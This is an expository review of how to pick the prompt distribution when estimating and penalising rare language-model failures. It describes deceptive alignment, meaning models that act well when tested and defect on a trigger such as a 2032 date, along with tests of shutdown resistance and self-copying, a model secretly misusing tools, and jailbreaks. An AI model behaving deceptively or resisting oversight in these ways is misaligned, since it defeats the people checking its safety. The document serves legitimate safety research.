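# Choosing the Input Distribution for Penalties on Rare Language Model Failures

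## What it means to penalise a failure probability over prompts

A language model takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and writes a reply. Developers train it by lowering its loss, a number that measures how bad its replies are on average over a large sample of prompts. A failure that occurs once in a hundred million prompts barely changes this average, so a model can have a low loss and still do something terrible on a few inputs. One proposed remedy is to estimate the probability of such a failure, even if nobody has ever seen it happen, and then train the model to lower that estimate. This probability is defined only relative to a distribution of prompts, so developers have to choose one, and their choice largely determines which failures get enough weight for training to remove them.

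### The quantity and the objective

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem the form that later work has mostly kept, under the name low probability estimation. Write M for the model and M(x) for its output on a prompt x. A failure detector C reads an output and returns 1 if the output counts as a failure, 0 otherwise. D is a probability distribution over prompts, here called the penalised distribution. The quantity to estimate is

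R(D) = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x ~ D,

which is the chance that a random prompt from D sets off the detector. Equivalently, if F is the failure set (all the prompts that set it off), R(D) is the share of D's probability that falls on F.

The definition requires only that D can be specified formally. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* mentions the output of a generative model as an example, so D could be the distribution of text a second language model writes when asked to imitate a user.

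The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, makes further assumptions about the detector C in a longer essay, *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The essay's example of the intended use is an engineering assistant that must never suggest an action leading to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. It assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful assistant can exist that never triggers C. It also assumes that running C on every output to block the bad ones would cost too much once the model is in use, and adds that blocking an output in a high-stakes situation might itself be catastrophic if there is no safe fallback.

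The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build a detector with those properties. By default, it pictures the detector as a weaker, trusted AI system with extra time to inspect each proposed action. Such a system could miss harms that a much smarter model had disguised, and it could also flag harmless outputs. R(D) measures how often the detector fires, so choosing a different D can't fix a detector that flags the wrong outputs.

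The model's reply can also be random. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or a fragment of one), so only the prompt is random. Chat models usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and pass on the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) hold a prompt fixed and estimate how often the reply to it goes wrong. R(D) can include both sources of randomness if the probability is taken over prompt and reply together, but D determines only how the prompt is drawn.

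To turn the quantity into something a developer can train against, Wu and Hilton suggest optimising the model to produce a lower estimate, for instance by gradient descent if the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters. They do not write out a full training objective. The natural one is

total loss = L(M) + λ · R̂(D),

where L(M) is the ordinary loss, R̂(D) is the estimate of R(D), and λ is a weight that the developer sets. The second term is the rare-output penalty. L(M) and R̂(D) need not use the same prompts, and usually the whole point is that they do not. The weight has to be large: if R(D) is 10⁻⁸, a λ of one million adds only 0.01 to the loss. A developer could penalise the logarithm of the estimate instead, so that each tenfold reduction earns the same reward however rare the failure already is, but an estimate of exactly zero has no finite logarithm, and estimates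 of exactly zero turn out to be common.

The closest objective to this one that anyone has trained language models on takes the prompts as given and penalises bad replies. It comes from *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025), which addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, where a reward model scores the model's replies. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model produces it. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad replies, so training does less and less to directly suppress the ones that remain. The paper's method, RePULSe, adds a separately weighted term to the training objective. A second model learns to propose low-reward replies that the main model might still give, and the added term lowers their probability.

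Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a toy problem with one prompt and replies of at most two tokens, which is small enough for an exact calculation. Standard methods cut the probability of a bad reply quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept lowering it at nearly the same average reward. On two larger but still small models, with 135 million and about one billion parameters, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of bad replies. These results support the general form of the objective, an ordinary loss plus a weighted term aimed at failures. They are weaker evidence for penalising R̂(D) itself, because RePULSe never estimates a probability over prompts and instead uses sampled bad replies to the prompts it has.

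### How this differs from training on failing prompts

The common practice is adversarial training. A red team of people or programs searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, and the developer trains the model on them until it no longer misbehaves. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may stumble on prompts the red team never considered, or search for them with more resources than the red team had. Once failures become rare enough, the search may find none, and the developer then cannot tell a safe model from one whose failures are hard to find.

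Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe a more everyday version of the same problem. A model can learn to refuse an elaborate, machine-optimised attack and still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into another language. They attribute this to the fixed list of training prompts, which covers natural requests poorly. Their method samples new prompts from a diffusion language model, a text generator that can take a harmful reply and generate requests likely to produce it. This moves from a list towards a distribution, although the training still uses concrete prompts and keeps those that most effectively elicit harmful replies.

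The rare-output penalty goes further in principle, because R(D) includes every prompt in D's support (those with probability above zero under D), even those nobody has written down. In practice, the size of this advantage depends on the estimator. Wu and Hilton note that if the estimator works by finding failing prompts, lowering the estimate amounts to training on those prompts, which is adversarial training.

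### What the distribution controls

Sort all possible prompts into groups that do not overlap: requests for cooking advice, forged messages from an administrator, and so on. For each group G, let D(G) be the probability that D gives to the group, its mass, and let f(G) be the model's failure rate on prompts that D supplies from within it. Then

R(D) = D(G₁) · f(G₁) + D(G₂) · f(G₂) + …

with one term for each group. Training changes the model, and so changes the failure rates. The masses stay as they were, because D fixes them before training starts. If training cuts the failure rate on G by some amount, R(D) falls by that amount times D(G), so the mass acts as a price on failures in the group. Where D(G) is zero, the model can fail every time at no cost. (D also decides how prompts are spread inside a group, which can affect f(G), but this makes no difference when the model fails on every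 prompt in the group, as in the example below.)

Suppose a model always fails on some group of prompts, and D gives the group a mass of 10⁻⁸. The simplest estimator is naive sampling, which draws prompts from D, runs the model on each, and reports the fraction that fail. Wu and Hilton allowed each of their estimation methods 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls. With that budget, we expect 65,536 × 10⁻⁸, or about 0.0007, failures from this group. Roughly one sample of this size in 1,500 would contain a failure, and it would put the probability at 1 in 65,536, some 1,500 times too high. If the model has no other fault, every other sample gives an estimate of zero. The penalty is then zero, as it would be for a model with no fault, and training gets no signal. As Wu and Hilton observe, a sample mean that is nearly always zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. In *Estimating Rare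 Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study the same range of probabilities, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and report that methods which search for triggering prompts often find none for the rarest targets and so also return zero.

If the model stays the same but D changes so that the group has a mass of 10⁻³, a sample of the same size (65,536 prompts) yields about 66 failures, give or take 8. The estimate is then accurate to within about 12 per cent, and the developer can also train on these failing prompts.

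| | Mass 10⁻⁸ | Mass 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| Model's failure rate on the group | 1 | 1 |
| Expected failures in 65,536 samples | about 0.0007 | about 66 |
| Usual result of naive sampling | 0 | close to 0.001 |
| True penalty if λ = 1,000 | 0.00001 | 1 |

The last row holds even for an estimator that returns the exact value of R(D), so the group would still contribute 100,000 times less to the loss in the first case than in the second. Raising λ to compensate also raises the penalty on every other failure by the same factor. Suppose a second group has a mass of 10⁻² under the first distribution, and the model fails on it one time in a thousand. This group contributes 10⁻⁵ to R(D), a thousand times as much as the group on which the model always fails, and no value of λ changes that ratio. A better estimator can therefore detect failures that naive sampling misses, but the relative weight of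 those failures still depends on the choice of D.

The second distribution also has a drawback. An estimate of 0.001 is correct for that distribution but does not measure how often the model will fail for actual users.

### Why failures this rare matter

A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁸ can still occur regularly if a model receives enough prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. Angell and colleagues calculate that a smaller service, with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply to each, would produce one harmful reply a day on average. At a billion queries a day, the group in the example would cause ten failures daily if users sent those prompts as often as D does. A developer might tolerate that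 rate for most faults. The Alignment Research Center reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, and by that standard a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic. When even one occurrence is unacceptable and deployment involves far more prompts than training did, training on ordinary samples cannot make the probability low enough.

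The prompts a model receives in use, its deployment distribution P, may also differ from those it was trained on. P shifts over time, and people can shift it deliberately. Once someone publishes a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training), a kind of request that was almost absent from the training data can become common within days. Wu and Hilton add a case that requires no attacker, goal misgeneralisation, in which a model has learned a goal that fits the training data but causes bad behaviour in new circumstances.

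They treat deceptive alignment as an especially hard case of such a shift. The term refers to a hypothesised model that behaves well when it believes it is being trained or tested, and badly otherwise. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects, from clues such as the newspaper articles in its input, that the year is 2032. Its failure rate on prompts that convincingly date from 2032 may be close to one, while the mass of those prompts in any training set assembled today is close to zero. In 2032, most prompts would belong to this group.

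The Alignment Research Center hopes that such a model would still be detectable, if only slightly. However well it recognises tests, it will probably misjudge the situation on rare occasions and act badly where its strategy calls for good behaviour. A benign model should almost never act catastrophically by accident, because catastrophic actions are complicated and unlikely to happen by chance. An estimator sensitive enough to detect this difference could tell the two models apart without being very accurate. The essay notes that this would fail if the detector raised false alarms more often than the deceptive model slipped, because the false alarms would hide the difference.

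### The candidates for D

Two families of estimator are designed to improve on naive sampling. Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and reweights the results to estimate the failure probability under D. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations, or to the scores it gives each possible next token, and estimates the failure probability from the tail of that distribution. Both methods require D as an input, so researchers must choose D by other means.

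One option is to base D on expected use, meaning the prompts people will probably send. Jones and colleagues do this when they forecast failures, explicitly assuming that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Another option is to make D very wide. To catch deceptive alignment, Wu and Hilton propose a distribution that gives some probability, however small, to every input the model could receive in deployment. The last option is to take D from a red team. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the team's whole procedure as a distribution over prompts and asking how likely it is to produce a failing prompt, even when it has not yet produced one.

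## The case for sampling from expected use

The simplest proposal is to make the penalised distribution D match the deployment distribution P as closely as possible. R(D) then translates directly into a number of incidents. If a model receives N prompts from P, the expected number of failures is

N · R(P).

The expected number of failures in N prompts drawn from P is N · R(P), even if the prompts are related, because expected counts add whether or not the events are independent. (For independent prompts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − R(P))ᴺ, which is close to N · R(P) when that product is small.) A developer can also calculate the failure rate needed to meet a target. At a billion prompts a day, a service that should average less than one failure a year needs R(P) below about 2.7 × 10⁻¹². The same calculation for any other distribution D requires an extra assumption about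 how D relates to P.

Matching D to P also weights failures in each group of prompts by that group's share of real traffic. A change to the model then lowers the penalty exactly when it lowers the number of failures that users will meet. Suppose instead that D gives forged administrator messages ten times their real share and leaves the rest roughly as it was. Training would favour a change that prevents one real failure on forged messages and causes five elsewhere. A developer might want that trade if failures on forged messages do more harm, but they can account for the harm openly by multiplying each failure by its severity and leaving the frequencies alone. When D equals P, the weight λ is also easy to interpret as the amount one failure counts, in the same units as the ordinary loss.

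Sampling from expected use also lets the developer check the estimated failure rate once the model is in use, by measuring the actual rate on live traffic.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI makes forecasts of this kind before it releases a model. As OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* explains, the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. The failure rate among the new replies is the forecast, and OpenAI can measure the rate again on real traffic after release. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper on the method, coverage then depends largely on replaying enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to spot the misbehaviour. Real conversations also contain few cues from which a model could tell that it is being tested.

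*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* compares replayed traffic with a collection of deliberately challenging prompts, which bears directly on the choice of D. For GPT-5.4, in categories of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed traffic predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, while the challenging prompts did so 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. OpenAI was testing its own method, and the direction of a change is easier to forecast than its size. For size, the news site AlgeriaTech reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and errors of around tenfold in some cases. It also reports that the replays exposed a previously unknown fault in GPT-5.1, which was secretly using its browser tools as a calculator.

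Replay is still naive sampling, so the number of conversations limits how rare a failure it can detect. OpenAI ran a version of the test on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Five models wrote new final replies, an automated judge graded them in 19 categories of misbehaviour, and OpenAI compared the results with rates from its own production data. One failure in a sample of that size corresponds to a rate of 0.001 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing any failure requires a true rate of about 0.003 per cent. The target of one failure a year at a billion prompts a day is about ten million times lower than either rate.

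### Forecasting a large deployment from a small sample

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to get past this limit by extracting more information from each query. A single reply shows only whether the model failed on that occasion. A query's elicitation probability, as they call it, is the chance that a randomly sampled reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Two queries may both produce a refusal even though one has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹ and the other 10⁻³, and a developer would want to know about the second.

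They then study how the largest elicitation probability grows as queries accumulate. The procedure has four steps.

1. Take a small evaluation set of m queries and compute the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p, and it spreads the values in a way that makes the next step possible.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ, and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
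4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that only one query in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

A straight line on this scale means that the size of the probability's exponent shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000, the top 1 per cent of queries start at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1 per cent at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. At the same rate, it should be about 2.7 at 10,000 queries, a probability of 0.002, and about 1.8 at 100,000, a probability of 0.017. A developer who saw almost no queries in the sample that failed more than once in 10,000 tries should therefore expect 100,000 queries to include one that fails about once in 60.

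Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, provides the justification for the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three families of distribution, and one of them, the Gumbel, has a tail that is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect the Gumbel. A language model's training loss falls along a power law as optimisation continues, and picking the worst of n queries is a little like optimising. This is only a reason to try the method, so the case for it depends on how accurate the forecasts were.

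The main experiments used requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one particular hazardous sentence, or of a keyword within it, which they could calculate without sampling any replies. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000 queries, and in one case 500,000.

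Another set of experiments tested for misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job), then answered two-option questions in which one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means being wrong by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest scores.

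| Forecast | Line through the tail | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous substances: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Hazardous substances: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Hazardous substances: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of queries above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.1 |

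The tail method does best in every row, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 per cent of their forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. So the method is usually good but occasionally useless, which isn't surprising when ten data points determine the line. More evaluation data helped, as 86 per cent of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten. The tail method also errs more often in the safer direction, underestimating the highest probability in 34 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for the baseline.

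The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor estimate of the probability of a harmful answer, since a model can give the same information in many ways. To address this, researchers ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 powers of ten on average, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the evaluation set gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of 3. In some cases, no evaluation query had failed more than half the time but a later query did, and the method predicted this in 75 per cent of them.

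These experiments test the extrapolation from few queries to many. They do not test whether D matches P, because models wrote all the queries and the evaluation and deployment sets came from the same pool. The deployment sets were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets, and Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries but could not check this. The slope of that line depends as much on how risk is spread across the pool as on the model. A different pool would have a different slope, so the forecast is relevant to users only to the extent that the pool resembles their queries.

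### Chance in the prompt and chance in the reply

The elicitation probability separates two kinds of chance that R(D) combines. Write f(x) for the probability that the model's reply to prompt x sets off the failure detector. Then

R(D) = E[f(x)], where x ~ D.

The average over x accounts for randomness in the prompt, and f(x) accounts for randomness in the reply. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, all the randomness comes from the prompt, so f(x) is either 0 or 1.

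Two models with the same R(D) can be dangerous in different ways. Suppose model A always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while model B fails one time in a million on every prompt. R(D) is 10⁻⁶ for both. Someone who sends the same ordinary prompt to model A a million times will almost certainly see no failure, but with model B the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. But anyone who finds a failing prompt for model A can trigger the failure at will and tell others how. A prompt filter could make model A safe but would not lower model B's failure rate.

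Angell and colleagues argue that safety evaluations neglect chance in the model's replies, because they typically collect many prompts, or search for bad ones, but sample only one or a few replies to each. The researchers put 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models, with no jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 replies to each request. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. The ranking of models also changed, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of replies per request passed about a thousand.

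### Estimating the risk of a single prompt

On this narrower view, the goal is to estimate f(x) for one prompt at a time. Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing replies from a modified copy of the model that produces harmful ones more often. They choose the strength of the modification automatically, using a tenth of the requests. A stronger modification makes harmful replies more common, but the replies also resemble the original model's less, which makes the estimates noisier.

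With 1,000 samples per request, the results mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall and estimating probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. They got similar results for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. The reduction was greater for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

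However, the smallest estimates, down to 5 × 10⁻¹², have no independent check. Ten thousand ordinary samples cannot confirm a probability much below 10⁻⁴, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful reply. The method also requires access to the model's weights and depends on an automated judge that can make mistakes. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

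Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, went much further into the tail with a much smaller model. They used TinyStories-8M, which has only a few million parameters and writes simple children's stories, and gave it a fixed opening about a rhinoceros to continue for 100 tokens. In place of harm they measured the text's reading age with a standard formula, on the reasoning that university-level prose is an unwanted output for this model. (They also studied how probable the model itself considered each text.)

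Their sampler, a technique from statistical physics, starts with one continuation, cuts it partway through and has the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme scores. Many repetitions produce texts that the model would almost never write in ordinary sampling. Because the researchers know how strongly the rule favours each score, they can recover the original probabilities. They combine runs at several strengths to cover the whole range of scores.

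With about 400 million tokens for each method, direct sampling produced no samples in most of the tail, while the new sampler covered it. In their conference slides, Dorman and colleagues report probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples, and claim an improvement by a factor of 10⁸. That factor seems to come from the number of direct samples needed to see such an event once, and is not a measured gain in accuracy. When the researchers doubled the length of their runs, some tail estimates changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude.

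The sampler does not need access to the model's weights, so it can be used on commercial models. It needs a score that varies smoothly, because a detector that returns only 0 or 1 cannot guide the sampler until a failure has appeared. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother measure that correlates with the failure, but such measures can go wrong. Many of their texts with the highest reading age were mostly one nonsense syllable repeated dozens of times. The method also took 400 million tokens for one measure on one prompt.

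Logit path extrapolation, a technique from May 2026, estimates the failure rate by extending a trend line, whereas Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. It blends the scores (logits) that a model gives each possible next token with those from a less safe variant. A setting α controls the blend, from 0 (only the variant) to 1 (only the original model). Failures are common at low α, so a few samples are enough to measure the rate there. The logarithm of the rate falls in a roughly straight line as α rises, so extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate for the original model.

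The test of this technique used Qwen 3 4B and harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify the requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Logit path extrapolation matched naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies, and beat importance sampling. But a method can do well on this test by ranking the requests correctly, even if all its probability estimates are wrong by the same factor. The straight line was also observed in only one model. Extrapolating from it could give wrong estimates if the variant fails differently from the original, because the original's typical failure might then not become more common along the path.

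### Which prompts to estimate, and how to weight them

An accurate estimate of a model's failure probability on one prompt can still be a poor guide to its failures in deployment. Angell and colleagues show this themselves. They had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the model under test, and estimated f(x) for all of them. Rewording often shifted the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording. Direct sampling on 100 of the requests supported this pattern. Within 100 tries per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer at least once to 11 per cent of the originals and 61 per cent of the worst rewordings.

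Suppose that users make this request in only those two forms. If one user in a hundred chooses the worse form, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 500. If one in a million does, the rate is about 1 in 900,000. Both calculations use the same two values of f(x), so the difference comes entirely from the weights. Those weights are a distribution over prompts, so anyone who wants a failure rate for a deployment has to choose D. The 25 rewordings can't replace that choice, because nothing suggests that users would choose them equally often.

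To get from single prompts to a deployment, Angell and colleagues assume a distribution of queries and estimate the share of them whose risk is at most some threshold τ. If that share is F(τ), the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They estimated F from 30 per cent of their 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the risk on the other 70 per cent. This fills a gap in Jones and colleagues' method, which mostly relied on the probability of a fixed sentence, but it is an easy test. If the split was random across all the rewordings, as the description suggests, nearly every request in the larger set also had a rewording in the smaller one. They say that modelling what ordinary users send would be a valuable next step. Their own experiments had to use fairly high-risk prompts, since a typical harmless prompt would have produced too few failures to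 check the method.

### Attacks and situations that past traffic does not contain

The main objection to sampling from expected use is that developers can observe only past use. If D is a log of old conversations, the penalty covers only the prompts in that log. A developer could train a text generator on the log and use its output as D, which would give some probability to unseen prompts. But a generator that imitates the log well will still give very little probability to prompts unlike those in the log.

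Suppose a certain attack makes up one in a billion prompts in last month's traffic, and the model always fails on it. At a billion prompts a day, that is one failure a day. Then someone publishes the attack, and its share rises to one in ten thousand. The same model now fails 100,000 times a day. The estimate of one failure a day was correct for last month's traffic, but a low R(P) means a low failure rate on new traffic only as long as no failing prompt becomes much more common.

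Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it as its capabilities grow, but they hope that past queries will be representative for many kinds of risk. They suggest running small trials before release and tracking the highest elicitation probability on live traffic afterwards. Updating D regularly in this way should work well for faults that a developer can tolerate a few times. It is too late for a failure that must never happen, because D can include new prompts only after they arrive.

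Even without attackers, P does not fully exist before release, because it depends partly on the model. When OpenAI replays a conversation, the earlier turns contain the old model's replies and the user's reactions to them. A new model that answered differently from the start would have received different follow-up messages. The replay may drift further from what would have happened as the conversation gets longer. Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user in multi-turn conversations, which would make the estimate depend on the simulator's quality.

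Deceptive alignment shows both the strength and the weakness of sampling from expected use. A model's deception is more likely to show up in real conversations than on an artificial benchmark, because real conversations contain few signs of a test. But if the deceptive behavior depends on something that has not happened yet, as in Hilton's example of 2032, the log contains only conversations from before the trigger.

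## The case for a distribution wide enough to cover every prompt

To cover triggers that appear in no log, Wu and Hilton propose giving every possible deployment prompt some probability and using an estimator that can measure very small values of R(D). R(D) is then zero only if the model never fails, and no new attack or event can produce a prompt outside D's support. However, R(D) no longer translates into a number of incidents, because most of D's probability mass may lie on prompts that nobody will ever send.

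### Adding noise, up to pure randomness

The Alignment Research Center suggests building such a distribution by adding noise to the training data. More noise makes the distribution wider and more likely to contain a failing prompt. At the limit, nothing remains of the original prompts and D becomes uniform, meaning every string of tokens of a given length is equally likely. The uniform distribution therefore includes every failing prompt of that length.

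The suggestion leaves the type of noise open. A simple version would go through a training prompt token by token and, with probability ε, swap each one for a random token from the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the chance of turning one prompt of n tokens into another that differs from it in k places is about

(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ · (ε/V)ᵏ.

This probability is above zero for any ε between 0 and 1, so even light noise covers every prompt of that length. Light noise keeps most of the probability mass close to real conversations, while the uniform distribution spreads it evenly over all strings of tokens, almost all of which are gibberish.

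### The year 2032

Hilton expects an intelligent model to recognize a test for the 2032 trigger that only changes the dates in today's newspaper articles, because other details will not fit. For example, an article dated 2032 might name someone who is unlikely to be president then.

Hilton suggests randomising whatever the testers do not know. They cannot know who will be president in 2032, so the articles in D use a random name, and other unknown details are also chosen at random. Most of these articles will be unconvincing, but Hilton hopes that in some of them the details will fit together well enough to fool the model. The testers then need only a distribution that contains a convincing article, without having to find the article.

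Suppose that half the articles in D carry the date 2032 and that each article has three details, each drawn at random from its own list of 1,000 names. If the model accepts only one combination of names, the probability of drawing a convincing article is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. But the model has no data from 2032, and if it therefore accepts any of 20 plausible names for each detail, the probability rises to 4 × 10⁻⁶. Under the distribution of past traffic, the probability is zero in both cases.

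Even at the higher rate, a sample of 65,536 prompts would usually contain no failures, so the plan depends on a better estimator. Hilton imagines one that examines the model's internals and finds, for instance, three neurons that each check for one detail. If the estimator can determine that the model would misbehave when all three fire together, it can estimate how often that happens even if no sampled article fires them all. The developer can then train the model to lower the estimate.

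An audience member asked Hilton why the failure rate on an ordinary distribution should be informative about the rate on an adversarial one. Hilton answered that adversarial training has the same difficulty, since its designers also have to think of plausible situations, but he was not sure that this settled the question. Randomising the details makes the designers' task easier, because they need to know which details the model checks but not which values will trigger a failure. It does not help if the failure depends on a detail that nobody thought to vary.

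### Why a rough estimate might be enough

The Alignment Research Center argues that a rough estimate can tell a deceptive model from a benign one. This depends on how unlikely a benign model is to cause a catastrophe by accident, and one of the Center's illustrations suggests that the probability could be tiny. In the illustration, the failure detector fires only if an action scores too high in 20 respects at once, and a separate feature inside the model drives each score. If each feature is active on one prompt in 100, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 are active on the same prompt is 10⁻⁴⁰.

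Suppose a deceptive model misjudges its situation on one prompt in a billion and acts on its plan, which activates all 20 features together. Its failure probability is 10⁻⁹, which is 31 powers of ten higher than the other model's. An estimator could be wrong by a factor of a million in either direction and still separate the two models.

The Alignment Research Center also mentions a deceptive model that cannot tell training from deployment. It could misbehave at random, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to misbehave eventually in deployment, which usually lasts longer. If it misbehaves equally often on every prompt, R(D) is the same for any D, so widening D does no harm.

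The example of the 20 features also shows how the method could fail. An estimator that treats the features as independent in both models will return 10⁻⁴⁰ for both, which is wrong by 31 powers of ten for the deceptive model. A reader raised this objection in a comment on the Alignment Research Center's essay, using the example of a model that plans to defect once someone factors a famously large number and that runs N consistency checks to make sure nobody is fooling it. When the event is real, all N checks pass together. An estimator that misses this common cause will underestimate the risk by a factor that grows exponentially with N. If ten checks each pass on one prompt in 100, and always on the same prompts, the true probability is 10⁻² but the estimate is 10⁻²⁰.

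The reader expected this pattern to be fairly common, because networks often combine many pieces of evidence for a single conclusion. Hilton's three neurons are a small example. Missed connections can also make an estimate too high. For example, a model might invent fake weapon instructions for a science fiction story but never give real ones, and an estimator that misses the difference will report a danger that does not exist. The reply on the Center's behalf agreed with these points and conceded that it was "not that likely that everything pans out as hoped".

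### How fast the probability shrinks

The language models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Under the uniform distribution, the probability that one exact five-token phrase appears at a fixed position is

(1/48,262)⁵ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² random prompts, about 4.3 billion, to obtain true probabilities for comparison. Seeing the five-token phrase once would take, on average, 60 trillion times as many prompts. Even a two-token phrase has a probability of only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the range they tested.

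If a trigger can occur anywhere in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, its probability rises about a thousandfold. If a million different five-token phrases would work equally well, the probability rises by another factor of a million, but still only to 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Whether noisy training data does better depends on what else the model's input must contain. The table compares the two constructions for 100-token prompts and a five-token phrase that does not appear in the training data. In the noisy version, each token has a 5 per cent chance of being replaced with a random one.

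| What sets off the failure | Uniform | Noisy training data |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase at a fixed position, with anything around it | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The phrase, with the other 95 tokens exactly as in any of a billion training prompts | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶⁰ | 9 × 10⁻³³ |

The uniform distribution is better for a trigger phrase that works in any context, because it changes every token and so has more chances to produce the phrase. It has almost no chance of activating a trigger that works only inside a realistic conversation. Deceptive alignment probably has this second kind of trigger, since random tokens are about as clear a sign of a test as a model could get.

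Hilton's randomised articles lose far less probability, because they vary a few details and leave the rest readable, but they do not cover every prompt. A developer could fix this by drawing one prompt in ten from the uniform distribution and the rest from the articles. Every prompt of the chosen length would then have some probability, but a trigger that the articles leave out would have only a tenth of its uniform probability. Any distribution can gain full coverage this way, so full coverage is worth little unless the important prompts also have enough probability.

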